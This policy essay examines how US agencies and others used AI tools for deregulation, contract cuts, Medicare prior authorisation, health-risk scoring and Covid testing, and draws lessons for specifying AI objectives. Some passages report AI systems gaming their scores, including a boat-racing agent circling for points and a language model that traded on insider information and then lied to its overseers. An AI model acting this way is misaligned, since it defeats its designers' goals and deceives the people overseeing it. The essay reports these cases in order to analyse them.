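DOGE promised staff at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) that they would make every decision, but its instructions treated the tool's proposed deletions as "the default case". An employee who agreed with a deletion only had to select AGREE. To keep a section marked for deletion, the employee had to write three or four sentences explaining why it was essential, then check whether any clauses within it could be deleted. To delete a section that the tool had recommended keeping, the employee had to write about one sentence.

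According to slides quoted in The Jackpot's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations*, by July 2025 the tool had completed "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" at HUD in under two weeks, which is more than 100 per working day. One HUD employee told the Post that the tool had made several errors, in which it misread the law and wrongly indicated that the people who drafted some regulations had misunderstood it. One employee's account can't establish an error rate, but if the tool were wrong about even 5 percent of 100,000 deletions, staff would have to find 5,000 mistakes and write three or four sentences about each.

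DOGE seems to have expected few corrections. Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool* quotes the same slides as stating that 100,000 of more than 200,000 regulations "can be deleted". Agencies then had until September 1 to produce their own lists, which DOGE would combine into a list of 50 percent of all regulations, the same total as before the staff review.

DOGE also planned to use the tool on public comments about proposed rules. It assumed that lawyers would need 10 hours to analyse and answer more than 100,000 comments without AI, or about a third of a second per comment, and 12 minutes with it. In FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, a former Labor Department employee called these assumptions "wildly incorrect" and recalled that the work often took weeks even when the department was in a hurry.

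### The government's case

The best argument for using an AI model to find obsolete regulations is that people had neglected the job. In February 2026 HUD removed its regulations for the John Heinz Neighborhood Development Program, which had received no funding since 1998 (*Removal of Regulations for the John Heinz Neighborhood Development Program*, 2026). A model that reads a thousand sections in a fortnight could find such regulations with little effort, and a sensible first question is whether the law still requires them.

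A HUD spokesperson said the tool was meant to "be additive" to the judgment of staff, according to The Lowdown Blog (2025), and the White House said it had not approved any single plan. DOGE's former general counsel has written that agencies still need lawyers and policy experts to do substantial work after using AI. Ascher and Lewis quote this remark in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* and accept that such work would change their legal analysis.

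They worry about agencies that approve whatever the model produces. They argue that an agency relying on a language model would have to explain to a court how it chose the model, wrote the prompts and checked the results. Some supporters of deregulation have similar doubts. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* asks whether an AI summary of public comments, checked afterwards by an employee, would meet the legal duty to consider them. If judges decide that it doesn't, litigation could use up the time agencies saved in drafting.

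Other departments have gone ahead with similar projects. The Treasury has reported a tool that can identify regulations to rescind and draft the documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). The Transportation Department's general counsel expects Gemini to produce a draft rule within 20 minutes, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*.

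### What the government rescinded

The government fell far short of DOGE's goal of deleting 100,000 regulations. OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, published the official count in *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192*. Agencies took 646 deregulatory actions in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, and 218 of these changed the Code of Federal Regulations, where the government publishes its rules. HUD took 14. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, where DOGE had credited the tool with writing "100% of deregulations", took none that qualified for the count. These figures are not directly comparable with DOGE's goal, because one action can remove many sections.

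Much of what agencies removed was already obsolete. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) reports that 428 of the 646 actions dealt with guidance and internal documents, and that most of the changes to the Code concerned obsolete programmes. The Treasury claimed 61 percent of the government's total savings without repealing any regulations, mainly by declaring old tax guidance obsolete. Trump had ordered agencies to remove ten rules for each new one, and they met the target by making the easiest deletions. The centre did find a slowdown in new rules, with economically significant final rules falling from 129 in 2024 to 43 in 2025.

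The administration's 2026 plan targets another 702 regulations (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations*). The government calculates that agencies had already achieved about $1.1 trillion in net savings in fiscal 2026 by July, though *The 2026 Unified Agenda* (American Action Forum, 2026) attributes much of that to a single rulemaking.

These repeals are hard to trace to the tool. A White House spokesperson credited DOGE with helping to achieve "historic levels of deregulation", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s DOJ Losing Court Fights Over DOGE, Musk Secrecy*. But a person familiar with the released documents told FedScoop that the documents do not show whether HUD wrote or rescinded any rule based on the tool's recommendations. HUD does not list SweetREX in its inventory of AI uses and did not answer FedScoop's questions.

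HUD has also considered whether the law requires its guidance and procedures in other decisions, perhaps made without AI. It withdrew eight fair-housing guidance documents under a test that included whether guidance was "statutorily prescribed" (Orrick, *HUD withdraws eight fair housing guidance documents as part of deregulatory review*, 2026). In May 2026 it dropped an extra environmental review of large housing projects, partly because environmental law did not require it (Orrick, *HUD removes environmental clearance officer review requirement for large housing projects*, 2026).

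Democracy Forward, a legal group that opposes the administration's deregulation, sued HUD and three other agencies in 2025 for records on their use of AI to cut regulations. In their answer to *Democracy Forward Foundation v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2026), filed on January 30, the agencies admitted that they had not ruled on the group's requests by the time it sued, but denied breaking the law. The group obtained the SweetREX slides and instructions through records requests, and these became public that spring. They show what DOGE asked the tool to do. The completed spreadsheets would be more useful because they would show how often staff disagreed with the tool and whose decision stood.

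### Contracts at Veterans Affairs

In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a DOGE software engineer, wrote a program to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could do without. The department runs hospitals for veterans, and the public goal was to cut waste without harming their care. ProPublica obtained the code and reported on it that June. The program prompted a language model to label a contract "munchable" if the work was several layers removed from patient care, or if the department's own employees could easily do it.

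The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, a few pages, and had no information about what the department's employees could do. It estimated that more than 1,100 contracts were worth $34 million each, some of which were worth about $35,000. It labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable". ProPublica confirmed that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research.

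These cancellations don't prove that officials followed the tool, and the department defended its contract review. Lavingia acknowledged that there had been mistakes and said he would never recommend that anyone run his code and simply follow its output. Better information would have fixed the contract values, but the test was also weak because people who never meet patients can still be essential to their care, such as the technicians who repair the scanners doctors need to make a diagnosis.

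DOGE staff used a similar shortcut on humanities grants in 2025. Newhouse (2026) reports in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* that they had ChatGPT judge, in under 120 characters, whether each grant involved diversity, equity and inclusion.

### Paying Medicare's reviewers from the savings

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, traditionally pays for most treatments without approving them first. In January 2026 it began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use AI to review requests for a limited list of treatments, including skin substitutes, nerve-stimulator implants and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. They must decide whether each request meets Medicare's existing coverage rules, and only a licensed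 clinician may recommend a refusal.

Medicare has wasted money on skin substitutes. Its spending on them rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024, an increase that no change in patients' wounds could explain. The pilot's question is also better defined than DOGE's because Medicare wrote its coverage rules before the pilot began.

The difficulty is in how Medicare pays the companies. They receive a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for measures of quality. Refusing a necessary treatment averts as much spending as refusing a useless one at the same price. Suppose a company's share is 10 percent and a treatment costs $5,000, so each refusal that stands earns it $500. If auditors check one refusal in 20 and always recognise a wrong one, a wrong refusal is unprofitable only if

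penalty × 1/20 > $500,

which means a penalty of more than $10,000. Doctors can resubmit requests and patients can appeal, which makes wrong refusals less profitable, but this protection depends on their having the time and energy to persist.

Lower spending alone would be weak evidence that the pilot works, because a company could achieve it by refusing nearly every request. A proper test would follow the patients whose requests the companies refused and count how many later won approval and how many became sicker without the treatment.

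### Healthcare costs as a proxy for illness

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues published a study in *Science* of a commercial algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to find patients who needed extra care. The industry applied such tools to about 200 million Americans a year. At the teaching hospital they studied, patients whom the algorithm scored in the top 3 percent automatically qualified for a programme that offered more attention from nurses and easier access to appointments. Doctors could refer patients with somewhat lower scores.

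The developers wanted to predict need, but they trained the algorithm to predict each patient's costs. Its predictions were accurate for both Black and white patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same illnesses, partly because Black patients found it harder to get care. They therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. If the hospital had selected equally sick patients of both races, the Black share of those who qualified would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

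The researchers then trained new models on the same data, changing only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it tested a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the bias by 84 percent. In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators demanded in a letter that the parent company, UnitedHealth, stop using the algorithm unless it could show that the tool was not discriminatory. In 2024 the federal government issued a rule requiring federally funded health providers to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in such tools.

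### Covid tests at the Greek border

Greece wanted to reopen to tourists in the summer of 2020 without letting in many people with Covid, but it could test only a minority of arrivals. From August to November, a system called Eva chose whom to test. Before they arrived, travellers filled in a form with details such as their age, sex and where they were coming from. Each day Eva used recent test results to estimate what share of each group was infected. It assigned most of the tests to the groups with the highest estimates and the rest to groups with little test data, to help detect new outbreaks in places that had seemed safe.

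Eva's designers, Hamsa Bastani, Kimon Drakopoulos, Vishal Gupta and colleagues, reported in *Nature* in 2021 that it found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have found with the same number of tests. They estimated the random-testing figure from Eva's own records, so it is less certain than a result from a trial would be. The comparison also does not show how many infections Eva prevented inside Greece. But finding infected travellers was a large part of what the government wanted, and a laboratory test showed within a day or two whether a traveller Eva had selected was infected.

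### Comparing the cases

| Case | Question put to the system | What counted as success | Human check | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deregulation tool | Does a statute require this text? | Regulations deleted | Staff could object in writing | Interpretation |
| Veterans Affairs | Is the work far from patient care? | Contracts to cancel | Department staff reviewed contracts | Interpretation |
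| Medicare pilot | Does the treatment meet coverage rules? | Spending averted | Clinicians recommend refusals, and patients can appeal | Incentive |
| Health-risk algorithm | What will this patient cost? | Accurate cost predictions | Doctors could refer other patients | Proxy |
| Greek border | Who is most likely to be infected? | Infections found | Officials set the travel rules | None comparable |

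The categories overlap. Distance from patient care was both a poor interpretation of "waste" and a poor proxy for it, and a quota for deleting half of all regulations gave DOGE an incentive to accept doubtful deletions. The Medicare entry describes a fault in the payment terms, but it is not evidence that the companies have wrongly refused care.

A better model would help with only some of these faults. It would misread fewer statutes and could process a whole contract. But the health-risk algorithm already predicted costs accurately, and a more accurate one would still have given low scores to sick patients whose care cost little. In the Medicare pilot, a better model could help a company find useless treatments or find the refusals that doctors are least likely to contest, depending on what the company asks it to do.

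Every system also had some human check, so having one is little evidence that a system's errors will be corrected. At HUD, employees had to do extra work to disagree with the tool. At the hospital, doctors could refer patients whom the algorithm had missed, but the researchers found that this corrected only a small part of the bias. In Greece, laboratory results corrected Eva's estimates every day, whether or not any official had noticed a mistake.

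## Which lessons carry over to AI objectives, and which do not

The developers of the hospital algorithm trained it to predict costs, although they wanted to find sick patients. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argued that gaps between what designers specify and what they want are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They see a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's actions during training, as an incomplete contract. Like legislators writing a mandate, the designers of a reward function can't provide for every situation. They sometimes can't measure what they care about, and they may leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later.

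### How people fill the gaps

Suppose designers reward a robot for carrying boxes across a room, and someone later puts a vase in its path. The reward doesn't mention vases, so the robot knocks it over. A worker paid by the box would walk around it, although their contract doesn't mention vases either. A court might make the worker pay for the damage, the employer might dismiss them, and most people would feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that AI systems also need a way to consult outside norms and institutions, and that designers couldn't provide this by programming in a fixed list of values. A sensible worker would let the vase break, for instance, if the boxes contained equipment that trauma patients urgently needed.

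The language models of 2026 have far more to draw on than that robot because they learned from an enormous amount of human writing. They can explain why nobody wants a broken vase and when it wouldn't matter. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) still applies the incomplete-contract argument to them, arguing that designers can't write a reward that fully captures complex human values. A model can also know the norms without knowing which ones apply. Doctors, insurers and patients all write about "wasteful" treatment but mean different things by it, so a model told to reduce waste in Medicare could follow any of several norms.

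### Routine supervision and rare crises

*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) proposes criteria for deciding where financial authorities should use AI. Danielsson and Uthemann think AI suits the routine supervision of individual banks, such as looking for fraud and poor risk management, because supervisors have plenty of data, the rules rarely change from one decision to the next, and most mistakes do little harm.

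The objective of preventing and containing financial crises is hard to specify in advance. A typical rich country has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43, and each crisis differs in detail from the last. Before 2008, regulators did not know that they needed data on how banks were packaging risky mortgages. The objective also changes during a crisis, because political leaders step in and decide what to save. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, asked how anyone can instruct an AI system "when we don't know what we want".

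The table applies these criteria to four tasks.

| Task | How often the decision recurs | When officials learn the result | Is the objective clear and fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking banks for fraud | Constantly | Weeks or months | Mostly |
| Choosing travellers for Covid tests | Thousands of times a day | A day or two | Yes |
| Setting the Fed's interest rate | Eight scheduled meetings a year | One to two years | For inflation, but not for employment |
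| Containing a financial crisis | Once in decades | Years, if ever | No |

Danielsson and Uthemann had in mind systems that learn from an authority's own data and pursue a set objective. An older VoxEU column, *Artificial intelligence as a central banker*, gives the example of EURISKO, a program that won a naval war game in the 1980s by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of the fleet could move faster. The column argues that a central bank's AI could not adjust its objectives as people can.

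This objection is weaker now. An operator can change a language model's objective by rewriting a sentence, and a current model would probably understand without being told that an admiral wants to keep the ships. A model can also attempt a task from a written description, without learning from thousands of past cases. But the authority still needs past cases to check whether the model does the task well, and for financial crises it has hardly any. Clear objectives still matter, because the operator and the model have to understand them in the same way.

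### Do models interpret a rule consistently?

Developers increasingly train models on written principles, often called a constitution or model specification, and use other models to judge whether responses comply. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 56 principles from the published constitution for Anthropic's Claude models. Five other models judged whether real chatbot replies complied with each principle. For 20 of the 56, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The judges split more than 85 percent of the time on a rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which is hard to apply to a request such as help with a spreadsheet. Telling all the judges to use the same method of interpretation, such as a narrow reading, generally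 reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for conflicts between principles by generating more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. They scored how strongly each of twelve models favoured either value, and the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases. Three models then judged 5,000 responses against OpenAI's published specification, and any two of them agreed only 68 to 77 percent of the time. When one response explained a simplified method of approving loans, one judge accepted it as educational, while another faulted it for giving financial advice without a disclaimer. The requests were designed to be difficult, so models would disagree less often in ordinary use, but a government agency's disputed cases are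 difficult in the same way.

A single model can also contradict itself. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, asked six models whether 500 conversations broke any of 57 rules, first presenting the rules together and then one at a time. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and advised trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when shown that rule alone, but found no violation when shown the whole set. The two methods gave conflicting verdicts in roughly 10 to 30 percent of conversations when there were two rules, and in 40 to 80 percent when there were all 57.

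Some of that increase is arithmetic. Suppose a model overlooks each rule's violation in 2 percent of conversations when it sees the rules together, and these lapses are independent. With two rules the verdicts conflict about 4 percent of the time, but with 57 they conflict

1 − 0.98⁵⁷ ≈ 68 percent

of the time. The lenient verdict may also be the sensible one, since lawyers interpret a provision in light of the whole text. That defence works for "be concise", which the models often excused. It works less well for a rule against pursuing objectives the model has not been given, which all six also applied more leniently as part of the set.

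Small changes in wording can also change how a model applies a rule. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) wrote 12 rules for counselling conversations as pairs of sentences with the same meaning, for example one affirmative and one negative. Six low-cost models changed their verdicts between the two sentences in 11 to 15 percent of cases. When a client only hinted at the situation that an exception covered, one model applied the rule literally in about 90 percent of verdicts and another in fewer than half. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) reports a similar problem with legal language. Models' judgments about the ordinary meaning of words depended on how the researchers phrased the question, and matched people's judgments only for some phrasings.

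Better models should reduce the plain mistakes. Han and Kim ran Claude Opus 5.5 for comparison on a set of constructed Korean conversations. Its verdict changed between affirmative and negative wordings in 3.5 percent of cases when the rules were in Korean, and in none when they were in English. But a more capable model can't determine what "humanity's benefit" requires if the people who wrote the rule never decided. People disagree about such rules too, and none of these experiments shows that models are less consistent than human officials would be on the same cases.

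### Exploiting the score

In 2016 OpenAI trained a system on a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recount that it learned to circle around targets that earned points and never finished the race. Stating the goal in words does not remove the problem. In *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) describe an experiment in which researchers told a language model to maximise profits and comply with securities laws. When the model received private information, it traded on it illegally and then lied to its human overseers. Profit was easier to measure than compliance with the law.

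Two of the experiments on interpretation show how such a problem can arise in research meant to make models more consistent. He and colleagues had a model rewrite ambiguous rules and scored the revisions by how much different methods of interpretation agreed. One rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, and its revision required them not to "promote or condone" them. Measured disagreement fell by about 90 percent, partly because the revision required less. A neutral answer about medieval torture, which arguably breaks the original rule, satisfies the new one. Most of the seven people who checked the selected revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, so human review might not have caught this.

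Liao and colleagues trained a model to make its verdict on a whole set of rules agree with its verdicts on the individual rules. They foresaw that the model could take a similar shortcut and earn the reward by changing its verdicts on the individual rules, so they penalised those changes. The share of conversations with conflicting verdicts fell from 71 to 38 percent, while only 3.7 percent of the individual verdicts changed. The designers had to identify the shortcut in advance, as would whoever writes the Medicare pilot's payment terms.

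### Simulated interest-rate committees

In *FOMC In Silico*, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) simulated the FOMC with twelve copies of a language model, each playing one voting member. Each copy receives its member's biography, speeches and policy leanings, along with the economic data available at the time. The copies discuss the economy and then interest rates, the one playing the chair makes a proposal, and all of them vote.

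Over 218 meetings from 2000 to June 2026, the simulated rate differed from the actual rate by an average of 0.083 percentage points. The Fed left rates unchanged at most meetings, so the fairest test is the 74 at which it changed them. At those meetings, the average error was 0.13 points, compared with 0.37 for a forecast of no change. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reported that a similar system was accurate on 15 out of 16 meetings (93.75 percent) in 2023 and 2024.

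These results overstate how well the simulation would do in real use. Kazinnik and Sinclair reset it to the Fed's actual rate before each meeting, so errors could not build up. Holm-Hadulla (2026) noted in *Discussion of FOMC in Silico* that an earlier version was much less accurate in an unconditional test. The underlying model could also recall the Fed's decision for 97 percent of the meetings when asked directly. The simulation's errors were about as small for the 22 meetings after the model's training data ended, which is evidence against simple recall. But the first two forecasts recorded for 2026 were a rate cut in April and a rise in June, and the Fed left the rate unchanged at both meetings.

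The test measures how closely the simulation copies the Fed, not how well it achieves the Fed's mandate. In January 2022, with inflation far above target, the simulated committee chose a rate of 0.42 percent while the real committee kept its rate near zero. This difference was one of the larger errors in the test, although many economists now think the Fed should have moved sooner.

The experiments with different instructions are more useful for writing AI objectives. Telling the simulated committee to care only about inflation raised its interest rate by about 0.06 points per meeting during the inflation of 2021–22. In a fictional recession with high inflation, replacing four of the twelve members with historical figures known for fearing inflation, rather than four known for worrying about jobs, raised the rate by 1.68 points over four meetings. These results come from different scenarios,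 and the second effect had four meetings to build up. Still, the members' descriptions seem to have mattered far more than the formal goal, so an agency that publishes an AI system's goal but keeps its background instructions secret may be withholding the instructions that decide most cases.

### Institutional devices applied to AI

The practice of publishing definitions carries over best. Zhang and colleagues tested OpenAI's specification because it was the only detailed one public at the time, and found principles in it that no response could satisfy at the same time. Outsiders can find problems in a published specification, as commenters do in a proposed regulation, and they can use thousands of test cases to do it. Han and Kim's results also suggest that drafters should state requirements affirmatively where possible.

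Ranges are useful in AI objectives for a different reason than in central banking. A score that stops rising once the result is good enough removes the reason to push a flawed measure to an extreme. But all results inside the range then count as equally good. Zhang and colleagues found a case in which several models rightly refused to explain how to build a gun from household items. The judges passed them all, although some models suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves and others offered no alternative.

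The evidence on exemptions is mixed. Liao and colleagues used an automated process to rewrite their 57 rules, and the two best versions stated which rules take priority and when some do not apply. Verdicts on around a fifth of new test conversations changed from conflicting to consistent, while verdicts on 4 percent changed the other way. But Han and Kim found that models disagree with one another much more about negative, conditional and exception clauses than about affirmative ones. An agency should therefore write down its exemptions, as New Zealand did for supply shocks, and test whether the model applies them as intended.

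Stated reasons are less informative when they come from a model, because its explanation may not describe what produced its answer. In Han and Kim's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that a counsellor had summarised the conversation, then judged that the counsellor had broken the rule requiring a summary. Requiring reasons still helped, since the judges agreed more often when they had to write a rationale first. An agency can also check the facts a reason cites, such as a missing invoice, without trusting the model's account of how it reached its answer.

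Scheduled review is easier with AI in one respect, because an agency can run last year's claims through a new objective overnight and compare the results, whereas nobody can rerun 2021 with a different inflation target. But a fixed schedule is a poor guide to when reviews are needed. Different models can produce different results from the same wording, so replacing the model can change the policy even if nobody edits the objective. Each new version should therefore trigger a review.

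An outside interpreter is the hardest device to reproduce. Courts give a phrase one meaning that applies to everyone, publish their reasoning, and follow their own precedents. A second AI model can flag doubtful cases, but the three AI judges in Zhang and colleagues' study disagreed too often for any one judge's decision to be final. Choosing a checker from another company may not help much, because Han and Kim found that models from the same provider agreed with one another no more than models from different providers. Someone with legal authority still has to decide disputed cases and make sure the objective changes to match.

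### Where the comparison breaks down

Institutional safeguards depend on people acting slowly enough for others to object. Mervyn King's open letters came every three months, and most federal rules take effect at least 30 days after publication. An AI system can finish a year's work before the first appeal arrives. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI at private banks to shorten some crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours, and suggest that central banks may need to lend automatically when markets hit preset triggers. Central banks would then have to write exact decision rules for crises, where they know least about what they will want. For less urgent work, an agency can slow the system down by processing claims in batches and waiting for appeals.

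Errors also spread differently when one model replaces many examiners. Suppose 100 examiners handle 1,000 claims each, and each examiner has a 5 percent chance of misreading a rule. On average, five of them will misread it, which affects 5,000 claims. If one model handles all the claims and has the same 5 percent chance, the average is still 5,000, but the actual number is either zero or 100,000. The examiners' errors are also easier to notice, because people in the same position get different answers. But correcting the model once corrects every later decision.

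Giving copies of a model different roles doesn't make their errors independent. In 2022 the Fed raised its rate by 0.75 percentage points at several meetings, while Kazinnik and Sinclair's twelve simulated members repeatedly settled on smaller increases.

Officials can lose their jobs, reputations or freedom. Danielsson argues that such incentives don't work on AI, which doesn't care about prison or a lost bonus. This is right about deployed systems, though training uses rewards and penalties to change how a model behaves. Liability therefore has to rest with people. If neither the agency's managers nor the vendor loses anything when a model wrongly refuses a claim, nobody has a human worker's personal incentive to avoid harm.

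Officials' motives are uncertain too, but investigators can question officials under oath and read their emails, and officials know they can be punished for lying. A model can give a plausible explanation when asked, but the insider-trading experiment showed that the explanation can be false. Tests of how a system behaves across many cases are therefore better evidence than its own explanation of its behavior.

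### An agent told to reduce improper payments

Suppose a benefits agency gives an AI agent the goal "reduce improper payments" and 100,000 claims to screen, of which 5 percent are improper. The agent catches 90 percent of improper claims (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95 percent of proper ones (its specificity). It therefore flags

0.90 × 5,000 = 4,500 improper claims and 0.05 × 95,000 = 4,750 proper ones.

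More than half of the people the agent flags have done nothing wrong, even though both accuracy figures sound high. If the agency scores the agent on payments stopped, each wrongly flagged claim adds as much to the score as a correctly flagged one.

| Setting | Improper claims stopped | Proper claims stopped | Score for payments stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (90 percent sensitivity, 95 percent specificity) | 4,500 | 4,750 | 9,250 |
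| More cautious (80 percent and 99 percent) | 4,000 | 950 | 4,950 |
| Flag everything | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

The more cautious setting spares 3,800 honest claimants and misses 500 more improper claims, but its score is little more than half as high. An agent that stops every payment gets the highest score. The score also leaves out underpayments, which US law counts as improper.

The six steps that lead from a mandate to a decision give a better objective.

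1. The goal in words: pay every valid claim correctly and on time, and don't pay invalid ones.
2. The authorised interpreter: the agency's appeals board decides what counts as improper, and the agent follows its published decisions.
3. The indicators: improper claims that an examiner has confirmed without seeing the agent's verdict, proper claims delayed, underpayments corrected, and errors found in a random sample of claims the agent passed.
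4. The value: delay no more than 1 percent of proper claims and, within that limit, find as many errors as possible.
5. The decision rule: the agent can pay a claim or refer it to an examiner, naming the rule and the document in doubt, but can't refuse it. The agency pays claims for urgent needs first and checks them later.
6. The review: the agency reruns a fixed set of past claims whenever the model, the instructions or the law changes, and stops the agent if the delay limit is breached.

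The cautious setting just meets this objective, since 950 is 1 percent of 95,000. The agency would still have trouble knowing how many improper claims the agent misses. At that setting it passes 95,050 claims, of which 1,000 are improper. A random audit of 1,000 passed claims would find ten or eleven improper ones on average, but by chance it could find anywhere from 5 to 17. Officials couldn't tell from one such audit whether the agent was catching about 70 percent of improper claims or nearly 90.

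Successful screening could also make the agent look worse. If screening deterred false claims and the improper share of claims fell to 2 percent, the same agent would flag 1,600 improper claims and 980 proper ones. The share of its flags that were correct would drop from 81 to 62 percent.

Some claims have no settled answer. If an eligible family submits a form without a signature, paying the claim breaks a rule even though the family is entitled to the money. The appeals board can decide the case, but it has to choose whether an "improper" payment is one that breaks a rule or one that goes to someone who isn't entitled to it. An agent that follows the board can be no clearer about what counts as improper than the board's decisions are.

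The 1 percent limit is also a choice. Suppose stopping an improper claim is worth 1 and delaying a proper one counts as a loss of w. The original setting is then worth 4,500 − 4,750w and the cautious one 4,000 − 950w, so the cautious setting is better if w is more than 500/3,800, or about 0.13. An official who thinks a late payment is a minor nuisance will put w below that, while one who has met families waiting for rent money will put it well above. The instruction to "reduce improper payments" doesn't specify w, and data on past claims can't determine it.
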